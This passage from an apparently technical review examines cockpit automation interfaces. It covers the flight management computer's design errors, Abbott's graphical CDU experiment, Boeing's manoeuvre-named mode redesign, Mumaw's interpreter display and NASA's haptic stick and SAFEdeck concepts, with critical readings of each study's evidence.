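| Format | Types R6 | Dashes show that the field accepts an entry, but not in what form | Side first, as L or R, then the distance, up to 99 miles |
| Insert | Presses the line key beside OFFSET, then EXEC | Both have labels | Nothing |

The unit prompts the pilot for two of the four stages, but the pilot must remember the other two. Even the prompt for the page depends on the controller saying "route". The task takes only about half a dozen key presses, but a pilot who types 6R instead of R6 gets the message INVALID ENTRY, with no hint of the correct format.

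Even so, this example is favourable because the FMS has a function for the task. It has no function for a clearance to descend and cross a waypoint at a given altitude and speed. The pilot can type both restrictions into the flight plan, but Sherry and colleagues point out that this does not guarantee a suitable descent. The pilot may have to calculate the rate of descent and then find a combination of speed, thrust and airbrakes that achieves it. Their list of unsupported tasks also includes climbing through an intermediate altitude restriction, which the controller had cleared the Peble One crew to do.

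The claim that layout is not the problem gets some support from an experiment in which van Zon measured how quickly people could make accurate movements on different cockpit controls. Van Zon used Fitts's law, which predicts that a movement takes longer if the target is further away or smaller:

time = a + b × log₂(distance ÷ width + 1)

The logarithm is the movement's difficulty in bits, and a and b are constants fitted to each device. For a movement of 4 bits, van Zon's equations give about 0.7 seconds on the CDU, 0.9 on a touch-sensitive map and 2.1 on the rotary knob of the mode control panel. The CDU was also the most accurate. Its keys seem to be good, but it can still be slow if a task needs many key presses.

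Neither piece of work rules out typing mistakes. A pilot can remember the page and the format and still enter the wrong digit, and an analysis of what pilots have to know will not reveal that error.

### Five design errors

Sherry, Polson and Feary (2002), in *Designing User-Interfaces for the Cockpit*, added a fifth stage, "verify and monitor", in which the pilot checks that the computer has accepted the entry, that the aircraft is responding as intended and that the result satisfies the clearance. They then described a common design error for each stage.

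| Design error | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The pilot has to recast the task | Calculating a descent to meet a crossing restriction | A function that performs the task directly |
| Nothing leads to the right page | Having to know whether an offset belongs under RTE or LEGS | Labels and page structure that lead to the task |
| Nothing shows the format | Planning a later climb by typing a slash, the altitude and the letter S | Lists and dialogue boxes |
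| Nothing shows where the entry goes | Flying direct to a waypoint by putting its name in the top left field of the LEGS page | Labels beside the fields |
| The display leaves the pilot to work out the result | A map that shows where a descent will end, but not whether the aircraft needs airbrakes or more thrust to end it elsewhere | A display of the aircraft's present and future energy |

Sherry and colleagues describe only fields that handle this stage well, so the direct-to example is an illustration. The conventional unit already follows some of the advice. For instance, pilots choose runways and published arrivals from lists instead of typing their names.

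Sherry and colleagues also report an analysis of 102 tasks on the Boeing 777's CDU. For 74% of them, pilots had to memorize a sequence of actions. They had to rely on memory to find the page in 35% of the tasks and to get the format right in 29%. These two problems together affect at most 64% of the tasks, so in at least 10% the difficulty lay entirely in other stages.

They also write that 46% of the tasks that arise less than once in 20 flights required memorised sequences. Taken literally, this means that rare tasks depend less on memory than the average task does, which fits poorly with their argument that pilots forget what they seldom use. The 46% may instead be a share of all 102 tasks.

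*Why the FMC/MCDU is hard to train and difficult to use* (Sherry, Diez and Boehm-Davis, 2003) cites research on human-computer interaction to show why reliance on memory matters. In that research, steps without visual cues took 2 to 10 times as long to train, and people who performed them infrequently completed them less than half the time. The general point probably applies to pilots, but the exact figures may not, because airline pilots get recurrent training and have a colleague beside them. The paper's own analysis predicts where pilots will have trouble but does not count how often they do. The paper is suitably careful in saying that the reliance on memory "may explain" the difficulty.

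### The same functions in windows

An experiment at NASA's Langley Research Center came closer to testing whether a new interface is enough. Abbott's *The Evaluation of Two CDU Concepts and Their Effects on FMS Training* compared a conventional CDU with a graphical one that used overlapping windows and let pilots edit items by touching them. Touching a waypoint on the graphical unit opened a window that showed all the possible changes and partly masked those that did not currently apply.

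Abbott deliberately kept the two designs similar. They were the same size, so airlines could in principle fit the new unit in existing aircraft. They had the same functions and terminology, an equivalent number of pages and a similar page structure. The graphical unit had no pull-down menus, scroll bars or resizable windows. These restrictions isolated the effect of windows and direct manipulation, but also excluded some of the features that Sherry and colleagues later recommended.

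Abbott modelled the conventional unit on the 747-400's but improved it slightly with colour and longer lines, so it could display a waypoint as DEN123/50 instead of DEN01. Both units ran on touchscreens, so the conventional one lacked physical keys. Abbott did not consider this important because the experiment was not about typing errors.

Sixteen professional pilots with no FMS experience took part, eight on each unit. They had a single day to learn what airlines spend much longer teaching:

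| Session | Minutes |
|---|---|
| Initial briefing | 30 |
| First simulator session | 110 |
| Two sessions of computer-based training | 130 |
| Second simulator session | 60 |
| Final simulated flight | 60 |

Participants trained on a flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco, and their final flight went from Denver to San Francisco. Another pilot, working for the experimenters, flew the aircraft while the participant operated the FMS, so the experiment tested route programming but did not test for mode errors. Two of the experimenters' pilots later marked each task as a pass or fail, using video, notes and key-press records.

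| Task on the final flight | Passes, conventional (of 8) | Passes, graphical (of 8) |
|---|---|---|
| Set up the FMS and enter the route | 3 | 2 |
| Change the departure runway while taxiing | 6 | 8 |
| Intercept a radial to a radio beacon | 1 | 7 |
| Insert a waypoint and fly direct to it | 7 | 7 |
| Build an approach path | 3 | 3 |
| Display a point abeam a waypoint | 4 | 5 |
| Insert a holding pattern | 7 | 8 |
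| Change the landing runway | 8 | 7 |

Only the radial task showed a significant difference. A radial is a line extending from a radio beacon at a given compass bearing, and the pilots had to join one and follow it. On the conventional unit, they had to make the beacon the first waypoint on the LEGS page before they could enter the course. On the graphical unit, they touched the beacon and entered the course in the window that opened.

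The radial task accounts for six of the eight extra passes with the graphical unit. Without it, the conventional unit has 38 passes out of 56 and the graphical unit has 40, which is nearly equal. A gap as large as the one on the radial task would arise by chance about once in a hundred times, but Abbott tested eight tasks, which made a chance gap of that size on at least one of them more likely.

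The questionnaires gave similar results. Pilots rated the graphical unit significantly better for working out how to turn a requirement, such as a clearance, into actions on the FMS. Their ratings of ease and speed of use did not differ significantly, nor did their answers on whether they could do each task and whether they could do it in the time allowed.

Some difficulties were the same on both units. Only five of the sixteen pilots managed to set up the FMS and enter the route, perhaps because adding a departure runway or procedure meant leaving the normal sequence of pages. Abbott also noticed that the abbreviations on the function keys confused both groups. A beginner could not tell from the label VNAV, for example, that climb, cruise and descent data were there. The graphical unit could hardly have helped with this, because Abbott had required it to keep the old terms.

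Abbott concluded that the graphical unit was marginally better and that the restrictions might have concealed larger benefits. With eight pilots in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate improvement. The pilots who marked the tasks had also taught the participants, so they must have known which unit each had used. The test came at the end of the same day, so it could not show whether the graphical unit was easier to remember months later, when the advantage of recognition over recall should matter most.

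### Whether to start with the interface or the functions

Abbott thought a better design should start with functions that match what pilots are trying to do, especially when they receive a clearance, and then link these functions through a sensible set of pages. Sherry and colleagues agreed, and warned that designers of graphical cockpits might "paint themselves into the same corner". If icons replace a text page, the pilot still has to remember the icons. They noted that even Microsoft Office users have to recall that a function exists and where to find it.

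Neither was opposed to graphics. Menus and dialogue boxes can remove most of the need to remember formats, and changing a route on a map requires less translation than editing a list of waypoints. They disagreed with the manufacturers about how much to expect from a new screen alone.

Abbott's radial task complicates the argument for changing functions first. Both units had the same underlying functions, but the graphical unit removed a preparatory step that the old pages had required. A new interface can therefore save the pilot some reformulation if the FMS already has the necessary function but makes it awkward to reach. If the function is missing, the interface can only make the instruction easier to enter. Honeywell's Cockpit Control Language presumably had this limitation too, because it passed crossing restrictions to an existing FMS.

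Manufacturers' own trials were encouraging. *Advanced flight deck for next generation aircraft* (Faerber and Etherington, 1998) reports that the avionics company Rockwell Collins tested an advanced FMS display against a conventional CDU and found statistically significant results in favour of the new design. *Trajectory Based Operations and the Legacy Flight Deck* (Lancaster, Riddle and colleagues, 2012), a Honeywell report for the FAA, describes a trial in which seven pilots tried interfaces adapted for clearances that specify an arrival time at a waypoint. The pilots liked both the graphical planner and the revised CDU pages, which suggests that text pages can be acceptable if they fit the task. However, the researchers did not measure performance and called their findings preliminary.

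Van Zon measured the performance of twelve pilots as they flew around storms in a simulator at Delft, using either conventional controls or a map on which they could drag the route with a finger. When pilots avoided the weather, the delay did not differ significantly between the two interfaces. But in the hardest scenario, which required large turns through a narrow gap, pilots using the map sometimes flew into the storm. Van Zon excluded 13 of the 48 map runs from the delay figures, but none of the 42 conventional runs. A few pilots accidentally left a waypoint behind the aircraft, which then turned a full circle to go back to it.

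The experiment only partly compared a graphical interface with the CDU. With the conventional controls, pilots steered around the storm with the heading knob, as they would on a real flight, and used the CDU only to rejoin the route. With the map they had no heading knob, so they had to reformulate "turn left now" as a change to the flight plan, a step the map had introduced. The scenarios also began only about 10 miles from the first storm, whereas pilots would normally act much earlier. Van Zon still considered the map a promising replacement for the CDU when pilots have time to plan.

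*Use of Touch Screen Display Applications for Aircraft Flight Control* (2018) describes a trial at the Netherlands Aerospace Centre (NLR) in which ten airline crews tried three touchscreen applications in a full-motion simulator and compared them with conventional Airbus controls. Two of the applications added new functions, one to help with a late change of landing runway and the other to help choose an alternate airport and create a route to it. Both significantly reduced workload, improved the crews' awareness of the situation and made the tasks much faster. The third application moved the autopilot's existing speed, heading and altitude controls onto the screen. It was sensitive to turbulence, and the researchers concluded that it needed further work.

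This is the best evidence here that functions matter more than graphics, though it isn't a clean test. The two successful applications changed the function and the interface together, and they replaced slow work on the CDU, whereas the third was an alternative to knobs that are already quick to use. Sherry and colleagues list changing runways among the tasks the FMS does not directly support, yet all eight of Abbott's pilots with the conventional unit managed it. Entering the new runway is probably the easy part. Late in an approach, the crew also has to decide whether to accept the change and prepare the aircraft for it, and NLR designed its runway application to help with both.

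Graphics can also spare pilots some of the translation they otherwise do in their heads. Reitsma (2025), in *Elevated Levels of Automation for Aircraft System & Flight Plan Management*, tested displays that drew hazards and restrictions directly on the map. With current displays, some of the 32 airline pilots misread weather warnings written as lists of coordinates, and so overlooked possible routes. With the new displays, the pilots made better-informed decisions, but not necessarily faster ones. Some also relied too heavily on the colours, avoiding an airport or an area of airspace without fully understanding why it was marked.

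## Boeing's redesigned interface and the add-on interpreter display

In the early 2000s a group at Boeing redesigned the autopilot's modes, control panel and displays together. Two of its members, Daniel Boorman and the cognitive psychologist Randall Mumaw, described the result at a conference in 2004, and two years later they and L. R. Prada tested it. Mumaw had earlier outlined Boeing's Mode Awareness Program in *What's it doing now?* (2000). The program was meant to lead to better training and to changes in the interface and the flight management system (FMS).

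The newest airliners still had much the same controls in 2021. That year, *Plan B for Eliminating Mode Confusion* (Mumaw, 2021) proposed a less ambitious change, an extra screen called an "interpreter" display that would show what the existing automation was doing and leave the controls as they were.

### Modes named after manoeuvres

Boeing applied for patents on the redesign in December 2003. In *Apparatuses and methods for displaying and receiving tactical and strategic flight guidance*, Boorman, Griffin and colleagues (2012) count at least nine lateral and ten vertical modes in existing cockpits. They also object that the same flight path can have two mode names, depending on whether the instruction came from the mode control panel or the FMS, and that one name can cover quite different paths. They present these problems mainly as a cost to airlines, because crews need long and expensive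 training.

The new modes are named after manoeuvres, like the labels on the MD-11's guidance annunciator, but Boeing used the names on the controls as well as the display. A companion patent, *Systems and methods for presenting and obtaining flight control information* (Boorman, Bresley and colleagues, 2013), describes the scheme.

| Motion | Modes | Optional refinements, or submodes |
|---|---|---|
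| Lateral | L TURN, R TURN, HDG (hold a heading), TRACK (fly a straight line over the ground, correcting for wind), LAND | A limit on the bank angle; a turn that follows a set curve |
| Vertical | CLB, DES, ALT, LAND | A chosen vertical speed or path angle; a climb or descent that meets a waypoint's target; a set profile, as on final approach |
| Speed | None | None, but each target comes with its reason, such as "Econ" or "Flap Lim" |

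That makes eight names if LAND counts once. Rosenkrans quotes a presentation in which Boeing gives seven names and explains that landing uses the same modes as the rest of the flight, so the designers had probably dropped LAND by then.

CLB covers a takeoff, a normal climb, a go-around and an escape from terrain or wind shear. Boeing wanted each automated way of flying to correspond to a manual one, and rare tasks to be as simple as common ones. For example, if an engine fails at cruising altitude, the aircraft usually has to drift down to a lower altitude. The new panel has a button for this, while on some existing systems the crew must first change the cruising altitude and select an engine-out mode on the control display unit (CDU).

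The reasons shown beside the speed targets would have helped the MD-11 pilots whose most common surprise was the aircraft slowing down too early. They would have seen the next speed, and why the computer had set it, before the aircraft began to slow down, though not exactly when that would happen.

### Setting and checking a target

The panel has three columns, for lateral motion, vertical motion and speed. They follow the order in which controllers usually give instructions, so a pilot can work from left to right while listening. The top line of each column shows the current mode and target, and the line below shows what comes next. The FMS lists the stored route in the same three columns, with the same names.

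To turn to a new heading, the pilot does the following:

1. Turn the heading knob to the left or right. A preview window shows the direction of the turn and the new heading, while the aircraft keeps flying towards its current target.
2. Check the preview. Pulling the knob clears it.
3. Push the knob. The new heading moves up to the current line, and the aircraft begins to turn.

The aircraft turns in the direction the pilot turned the knob, even if the turn is 270 degrees and the other way would be shorter. In Hutchins's simulator session, the crew's heading marker was behind them. With Boeing's panel, they would have seen the direction and the target before committing to either.

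Boeing calls the aircraft "linked" when it follows the stored flight plan and "unlinked" when it follows targets from the panel. Each column has its own link button. In one version, the lateral display shows the next available leg of the route even during unlinked flight, so the pilot can see what pressing the button will do. Hutchins had criticised the lateral navigation button for hiding this information, and both patents list his report among their references.

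The altitude display handles the climb out of San Diego well, although the patents do not use that example. The crew would turn a knob to enter 14,000 feet as their clearance limit. The computer adds this limit to the flight plan and marks everything beyond it as not yet cleared. Because the 8,000-foot restriction comes first, the panel would show 8,000 as the current target instead of the 14,000 shown in the old window. To climb without restriction, the crew would dial 14,000 on a different knob, check the preview and push. That would unlink the vertical axis and remove the restriction.

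The speed column also contains a small diagram of the rule that Hutchins had tried to make visible, with arrows from "Pitch" and "Thrust" to whatever each is controlling. Rosenkrans describes a 1979 accident in which this might have mattered. A DC-10 stalled over Luxembourg after the captain selected a speed of 320 knots. US investigators thought the captain might also have pulled the speed knob, deliberately or not, which would have made the autothrottle control speed. The autopilot then stopped using pitch to hold speed and reverted to holding a rate of climb. The engines could not sustain that climb at high altitude, so the autopilot kept increasing the wing's angle to the airflow until the aircraft stalled. Pulling the knob would have made the two arrows on Boeing's diagram change places, but someone would have had to be looking at the diagram to notice.

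### The modes that remained

The redesign has far fewer modes, but some of the complexity it removed returns because lateral, vertical and speed control can each be linked or unlinked independently, which gives eight combinations. The panel clearly labels each unlinked column, but a pilot who thinks the vertical axis is following the flight plan when it isn't has made much the same mistake as one who confuses vertical navigation (VNAV) with flight level change.

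In Boeing's redesigned interface, one knob sets either a vertical speed or a path angle, depending on the position of a separate switch. The Airbus A320 has a similar arrangement. When one crashed in France in 1992, the accident report concluded that the crew had unintentionally commanded an abnormally steep descent because they believed the autopilot was in a different vertical mode. In its 2006 rules for new designs, the FAA asks manufacturers to consider errors that pilots have made when a single control sets several kinds of target. Boeing's knob still has two functions, but the design is safer than that history suggests because the pilot has to press another button to engage the setting.

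Pilots can switch off the clearance limit, and the aircraft then follows the altitudes in the flight plan. This would have helped the 737-300 crews who had not lowered the altitude in the window before a descent. But switching off the limit also removes the protection against starting down before the controller allows it.

Unlinking the aircraft from the flight plan deletes the altitude limit, and in one version linking it again does not restore the limit. If a crew leaves the flight plan for a few minutes to avoid traffic and then returns to it, the aircraft could climb or descend past the altitude the controller cleared it to. The panel would show the new target, so an attentive crew could catch this, but the redesign was supposed to eliminate this sort of side effect.

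### The 2006 experiment

Mumaw, Boorman and Prada presented their experimental evaluation of the new interface at a conference in Seattle in 2006. Mumaw's later article, the designer's own account, concludes that a handful of redesigns "succeeded in removing or reducing pilot confusion and errors". The article's summary groups several redesigns together and gives no separate figures for errors or training time with Boeing's interface.

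The claim about training needed testing at least as much as the claim about errors. Boorman and colleagues say repeatedly that they expect the design to take less time to learn, but they report no measurements of this in the patent. Faster learning is plausible for a new pilot, who would have fewer names to learn and could use the same ones on the panel and in the FMS. But a pilot with ten years on the old panel would have habits to unlearn, and an airline that flew both kinds of cockpit would have to teach both.

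### A screen that explains the old system

Mumaw's interpreter display leaves the panel, the CDU and the mode logic unchanged, so pilots don't need retraining on new controls. It is meant to show, in a simple graphical format, what the automation is doing now and what it will do next.

A display of this kind only has to receive data from the autoflight system, which already holds the active and armed modes, the targets, the stored route and the aircraft's position and speed. The added software can use this data to work out which target is in force, project the aircraft's path and mark where the automation will change what it is doing. NASA tested a comparable system at its Langley Research Center in Virginia. According to *Increasing Pilots Understanding of Future Automation State*, that system predicts the lateral and vertical path for the next five minutes. The researchers reasoned that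 many triggers for a mode change are hidden, or scattered so that pilots have to combine several pieces of information to know whether and when a change is coming.

A five-minute prediction is long enough to reveal many of these surprises. An aircraft climbing through 4,000 feet at 2,000 feet per minute will reach 8,000 feet in two minutes, so the display would show a forgotten restriction at 8,000 feet as soon as the crew engaged VNAV.

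Getting the data may be harder than it sounds. Feary and colleagues had to add a wire to their MD-11 simulator to get it.

### A descent towards ATANE

In February 2007, a Boeing 757 was at 10,000 feet, flying headings from a controller, when its crew was cleared for an approach. According to the captain's account, quoted by Rosenkrans, the first officer set 6,100 feet in the altitude window and selected flight level change, but the aircraft had to cross a point called ATANE at 10,000 feet or higher. The captain was checking the FMS and working out where they were in relation to ATANE. When the captain told the first officer to pull up, they were at about 9,400 feet and had not quite reached ATANE.

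The existing displays were correct. The annunciator would have named flight level change, and the window read 6,100. An interpreter display could have turned this into a picture along the following lines (an illustration, not one of Mumaw's published examples):

- **Now:** descending with the engines at idle, with pitch holding the selected speed.
- **Next:** level off at 6,100 feet.
- **Path:** a line sloping down from the aircraft and passing ATANE well below 10,000 feet.

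The line reveals the problem only if the display also shows the minimum altitude at ATANE. Flight level change ignores that restriction, so a display that drew only the targets in force would have shown an ordinary descent to 6,100 feet. That display would have answered both of Mumaw's questions correctly without helping the crew, who needed to compare what the aircraft was going to do with what the approach required.

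The warning would also have come late. The aircraft was already at the minimum altitude, so any descent before ATANE was too early, and a display based on the active mode changes only after a pilot engages the mode. Boeing's redesigned panel would have shown the first officer a preview before engagement, but it would have read DES and 6,100, which is what the first officer intended. The redesign would have prevented the error only if the crew had kept the vertical axis linked and entered 6,100 as the clearance limit. It is unclear how well that would work while the aircraft is following a controller's headings off its planned route.

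### What the evaluations measured

The University of Iowa's Operator Performance Laboratory and NASA's Langley centre helped Mumaw build and evaluate a prototype, with NASA funding. Mumaw's article describes this as initial work. Its reference list includes standard questionnaires for usability, workload and situation awareness, so the pilots presumably rated the display on all three. These ratings would not show whether the display helped pilots catch more problems.

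*Evaluation of Onboard System State and Path Awareness Technologies During Transport Operations* (Etherington, Mumaw and colleagues, 2020) describes a larger comparison in a flight simulator at Langley. The study compared two added displays with a cockpit modelled on the Boeing 787's. One, called "Automation Does What?", showed the aircraft's upcoming path and was apparently Mumaw's interpreter display. The other came from Lance Sherry, a member of the team who had earlier worked on the MD-11's new labels at Honeywell.

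Sherry's display addresses a different failure, in which part of the automation switches itself off and the crew don't notice. *Design of a Display for Alerting Cockpit Automation Function Configuration Changes* (Sherry and Donnelly, 2019) gives the example of American Airlines flight 903, which was slowing and levelling off at 16,000 feet as it turned into a holding pattern. The autothrottle had set the engines to idle and then disengaged by itself. Nothing restored the thrust, so the aircraft slowed to well below its minimum safe speed before the stall warning alerted the crew.

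The autopilot, autothrottle, lateral navigation and VNAV can each be on or off, which makes 16 combinations, and no single conventional display shows which one is active. Sherry and Donnelly's display draws the four functions as a diagram with switches. Magenta lines show targets from the FMS, green lines show targets from the panel, white lines show the pilot's own inputs, and anything disconnected turns grey. The diagram stays hidden until something changes. If the pilot made the change, the diagram appears for five seconds. If the automation made it, the altered parts flash for three seconds and the diagram stays visible until the pilot acknowledges it.

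Neither display covers every case. In some of the accidents Sherry and Donnelly discuss, the autothrottle remained engaged but was in a mode that did not control speed. Every switch in the diagram could then look normal, but an interpreter display that properly answered Mumaw's first question would show that nothing was controlling the speed.

Etherington and colleagues compared the displays with the 787-style cockpit through guided discussion and pilots' comments. These opinions can show whether pilots understand a display and would want it in their cockpit. The researchers also collected questionnaires, recordings of head and eye movements, flight data and experts' observations. Questionnaire ratings can show whether an extra screen feels like extra work, eye tracking shows whether pilots look at it, and flight data can show whether they corrected a problem sooner. The study's summary includes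 no workload scores or detection rates, so it does not establish that either display helped pilots notice more.

This emphasis on opinion was common in NASA's programme. Between 2016 and 2019, Langley ran a series of simulator experiments on added displays, including the five-minute path prediction. According to *Information Management to Mitigate Loss of Control Airline Accidents*, by Etherington, Kramer and colleagues, a technology succeeded if it worked in realistic conditions without unexplained behaviour or unintended consequences, and if the people evaluating it found it usable and acceptable. The team also measured other things, such as how efficiently crews completed checklists, but a display could succeed without any evidence that it reduced mode errors.

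### Redesign or retrofit

The two approaches can be compared on some of the incidents that prompted the earlier designs. The entries are inferred from the published descriptions, since no known trial has tested either design on these incidents.

| Incident | Boeing's redesign | Interpreter display |
|---|---|---|
| A forgotten restriction stops a climb at 8,000 feet | Shows 8,000 as the current target | Draws the level-off |
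| Heading select turns the aircraft towards a marker behind it | Shows the direction and heading before the turn | Draws the turn once it has begun |
| A change to the rate of climb cancels a level-off | Should keep the altitude, because the rate is only a refinement of CLB | Draws a climb that no longer levels off |
| A pilot types the wrong waypoint into the route | Shows the route more clearly, but accepts the entry | Draws a path to the wrong place |

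Boeing's redesign can take effect before the pilot makes an error, while the interpreter mostly shows the consequences. The difference matters little when the level-off is two minutes away. But in Palmer's simulator session, the pilot cancelled the level-off about 1,000 feet below the target altitude, so a crew that glanced at the interpreter's updated display would have had perhaps fifteen or twenty seconds to react.

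Mumaw's case for the retrofit is largely practical. Manufacturers are reluctant to change controls because of the costs of training and the risks of certification. An added screen avoids most of these costs and risks, and if it fails, it can mislead the pilots but cannot steer the aircraft. Boorman and colleagues thought airlines could also retrofit Boeing's redesigned panel without altering the main flight displays, but it would still have replaced the controls that pilots use throughout every flight.

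The add-on interpreter display is the cheaper approach, but it leaves pilots with the old logic, which many of the pilots Mauro and colleagues questioned could not fully explain. With the display, more pilots might foresee a surprise without being able to explain it. That may be enough if they only need to disconnect the autopilot, but to correct the automation and keep using it, they have to know which control is responsible. A drawing of the level-off would not have shortened the Peble One captain's procedure for removing the restriction.

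The display also gives crews one more place to look, when they already miss many changes on the annunciator. Sherry and Donnelly's pop-up reduces this burden during normal flight, but it temporarily replaces another page, and an automatic disconnection may come with many other messages at once. A pilot dealing with failed sensors might dismiss the diagram to get the previous page back.

The interpreter's predictions have to be right, including in the unusual cases where pilots need them most. VNAV chooses among dozens of possible targets, under rules that differ between aircraft and may change with a software update, so an interpreter that copied these rules would have to change with them. Rosenkrans reports that in 2003 researchers from NASA and the avionics company Rockwell Collins checked a simplified model of a regional jet's flight guidance and found hidden modes, ignored inputs and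 unintended side effects. An interpreter that left out one of these would make the same wrong prediction as a pilot who did not know about it. Using the FMS's own calculations would avoid copying some of the rules, but the FMS does not control the path when pilots use modes such as flight level change.

Faulty measurements are harder to guard against. At Brisbane in 2013, a wasp nest almost completely blocked an airspeed probe on an Airbus A330 during a two-hour stop, and maintenance staff missed it when they investigated the first abandoned takeoff. Etherington, Kramer and colleagues point out that a damaged sensor can send a wrong value that every computer downstream accepts as valid. An interpreter display given a wrong airspeed would draw a convincing but incorrect path.

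## Commanding the flight path through the stick: NASA's haptic control and simplified controls

Mumaw's interpreter display would have left the cockpit's controls as they were. Researchers at NASA's Langley centre proposed a much larger change: having pilots direct the automation with the stick and throttle they use to fly by hand.

Schutte, Goodrich and Williams argue in *Towards an Improved Pilot-Vehicle Interface for Highly Automated Aircraft* that airline pilots have to command their aircraft in three languages: one for the stick and throttle, one for the mode control panel and one for the control display unit (CDU). Commands in all three can be in force at once, and some take effect long after the pilot gives them, so a mistake may not show until much later.

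### The horse and the rider

In *The Naturalistic Flight Deck System*, Schutte, Goodrich and colleagues (2007) set out the ideas behind the later designs. They were thinking of small single-pilot aircraft, such as air taxis. They wanted the pilot to contribute common sense and creative thinking, and the machine to contribute precision, memory and tireless vigilance. The pilot would take part in anything with serious consequences for the flight, while the machine would do most of the work that is repetitive, predictable or very exact.

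The design also divides the cockpit into two systems to reduce mode confusion. The pilot uses the "Notional" system, parts of which are portable, to plan a flight, compare alternatives or review an earlier trip. Only the "Actual" system can control the aircraft.

The model for the Actual system is a well-trained horse. A horse can follow a track and avoid obstacles without instruction, but it doesn't know the rider's destination. The rider can hold the reins tightly and direct each step or leave them loose, and either way can feel the horse hesitate.

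### Sharing the stick

*Haptic-Multimodal Flight Control System Update*, by Goodrich, Schutte and Williams, describes the system as it stood in 2011. "Haptic" refers to touch and force. Motors in the stick let the automation move it, and the stick's position is the only link between the automatic guidance and the computers that move the control surfaces. A pilot with a hand on the stick therefore feels each automatic turn as it begins.

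If the pilot and the automation push in different directions, the stick settles where the forces balance, and the aircraft responds to that position. Designers can set how hard the automation pushes, from a light suggestion the pilot can overpower to a force strong enough to prevail.

On a tight rein the pilot flies by hand, with computers smoothing the aircraft's response, and the stick pushes back only near a hazard. On a loose rein the automation follows a path that the pilot has chosen, though never a whole flight plan. To join a new route, such as a published approach, the pilot does the following:

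1. Turn the aircraft by hand until it is pointing at the place where it should meet the route. The displays highlight that part of the route.
2. If the aircraft is pointing at more than one route, press a button on the stick to step through them.
3. Pull the trigger. The system draws a curved path onto the route and starts to fly it, moving the stick as it does so.
4. At a later fork, use the same button to choose a branch.
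5. To take over again, press another button or make a sustained turn away from the path.

The captain in Hutchins's study who changed the route but forgot to arm lateral navigation could not have made quite the same mistake here, because a single action chooses the route and engages the automation. However, if no route is highlighted, pulling the trigger makes the aircraft hold its present track. A pilot who pulled it a moment too early, without checking the display, could fly straight across the route, much as that captain did.

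The effect of a push on the stick also depends on its force. While the aircraft is holding a track, a moderate push adjusts the track, and a harder one returns the aircraft to manual flight. The automation can also engage without the trigger, when the pilot flies close to a displayed path and lines up with it. These still count as modes, although the pilot has no names to memorise and can at least feel whether the stick is moving by itself.

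The designers worried that turbulence would make pointing the aircraft impractical. Five pilots tried the basic tasks in a moving simulator at Langley, with and without turbulence. They generally found the system easy to use, and all five said it was easy or very easy to learn. Turbulence usually made their handling ratings only slightly worse.

### Twenty-four pilots over an imaginary island

The main experiment, which Schutte, Goodrich and Williams reported in full in 2012, compared three ways of flying a desktop simulator:

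- **Manual:** the pilot flew the whole route with the stick.
- **Haptic:** the automation flew each straight segment, and the pilot made the turn onto the next one and pulled the trigger.
- **Full automation:** the aircraft followed the planned route, and the pilot monitored it and entered changes in a graphical planner.

The 24 participants were private pilots with 50 to 300 hours of experience. They were instrument-rated according to the paper's abstract, but not according to its method section. Over two days, each flew four routes around a fictitious island with seven airports. They had to fly parallel to the planned route, change the plan and switch runways during the approach, while also adding two-digit numbers and watching for dots on a screen. In every condition, the stick vibrated and a sound played before a turn.

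| Measure | Haptic | Compared with | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers about the flight when the screens went blank | 67% | 62%, full automation | No |
| Self-rated awareness of position | 15.1 | 13.9, full automation | No |
| Self-rated awareness of progress along the plan | 16.9 | 15.3, full automation | Yes |
| Mental demand (lower is better) | 12.5 | 16.6, manual | Yes |
| Effort (lower is better) | 12.5 | 15.6, manual | Yes |
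| Sums answered per minute | 4.3 | 3.4, manual | No |
| Average time to notice a failure | 26 seconds | 117 seconds, full automation | Yes |
| Preferred by, for flying alone | 15 pilots | 6, full automation; 3, manual | Yes |
| Preferred by, with the extra tasks | 16 pilots | 7, full automation; 1, manual | Yes |

The pilots' preference for the haptic system is the clearest result. Most did not resent having to make turns that a computer could make for them. They most often chose full automation as the least work, and nobody chose the haptic system as either the least or the most work. On the detailed questionnaire, mental demand and effort did not differ significantly between the two.

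The evidence on situation awareness is weaker. Pilots felt better informed about their progress but did not answer significantly more questions correctly. Schutte and colleagues suggest that they asked too few questions to detect a difference. This is plausible, but the difference may also be small.

The times pilots took to notice a failure need more careful interpretation. In one run the automation switched itself off without warning. Under full automation, the aircraft kept turning in circles until the pilot noticed. With the haptic system, the pilot had just made a turn and found that the automation would not re-engage. The designers partly intended this, since a pilot who acts regularly has regular chances to discover a fault. But the failure came when the haptic pilots were about to try the automation anyway, so it was an easier test than a failure halfway along a straight segment would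 have been.

Each group in this comparison also appears to have had only eight pilots. The times varied much more under full automation, with a standard deviation of 117 seconds compared with 7 for the haptic system. Under a version of the test that allows for unequal spreads, the difference falls just short of the usual threshold for significance.

More importantly for mode errors, the experiment did not include a conventional cockpit. Schutte and colleagues present full automation as the most automated function of modern aircraft, but the pilots had no mode control panel or CDU. The simulator controlled speed in all three conditions, and every airway was at 2,500 feet, so the experiment left out most of what makes vertical navigation confusing. It shows that occasional turns by hand are acceptable and may keep pilots alert, but it does not show that pilots make fewer mode errors with a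 stick than with a panel.

### The 2016 proposal

In 2016 the same three researchers, Schutte, Goodrich and Williams, extended the idea to a complete cockpit in *Synergistic Allocation of Flight Expertise on the Flight Deck (SAFEdeck)*. Their design reduces engaging the automation to three steps: align, select, trigger. The pilot lines the aircraft up with a "behaviour", such as an airway, a holding pattern or an approach, selects it and pulls the trigger.

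SAFEdeck keeps a panel with knobs for heading, altitude and speed, but the knobs only set targets for the pilot to fly to. After dialling an altitude, the pilot starts the climb with the stick, gets a reminder near that altitude and levels off by hand, with some help stopping exactly on it. Crews would have less reason to be surprised by an automatic level-off if they normally levelled off themselves.

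The stick's motors can also guide the pilot's hand by creating two virtual slots in the shape of a cross, so a pilot can pull straight back to climb without drifting off the route. The slots bend to match the movements needed in hand flying. In a left turn, for instance, the pilot has to pull back slightly to keep the nose up, so the slot curves back. If the assistance fails, the pilot is already making the correct movement.

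Some of the assistance could itself cause confusion. When the pilot appears to be aiming for a selected altitude or heading, the system homes in on it but does not hold it unless the pilot separately engages the automation. A pilot who felt the stick settle at 14,000 feet might reasonably assume that the aircraft would stay there.

The automation still makes a few decisions alone. If the aircraft reaches the end of an airway and the pilot has done nothing, the automation follows the plan to the next airway and sounds a warning. The warning takes some effort to silence, so that pilots do not come to rely on this behavior. If there is no plan but published routes lead onwards, the automation makes an "educated guess". If the pilot remains unresponsive, it makes an emergency landing at the nearest acceptable airport.

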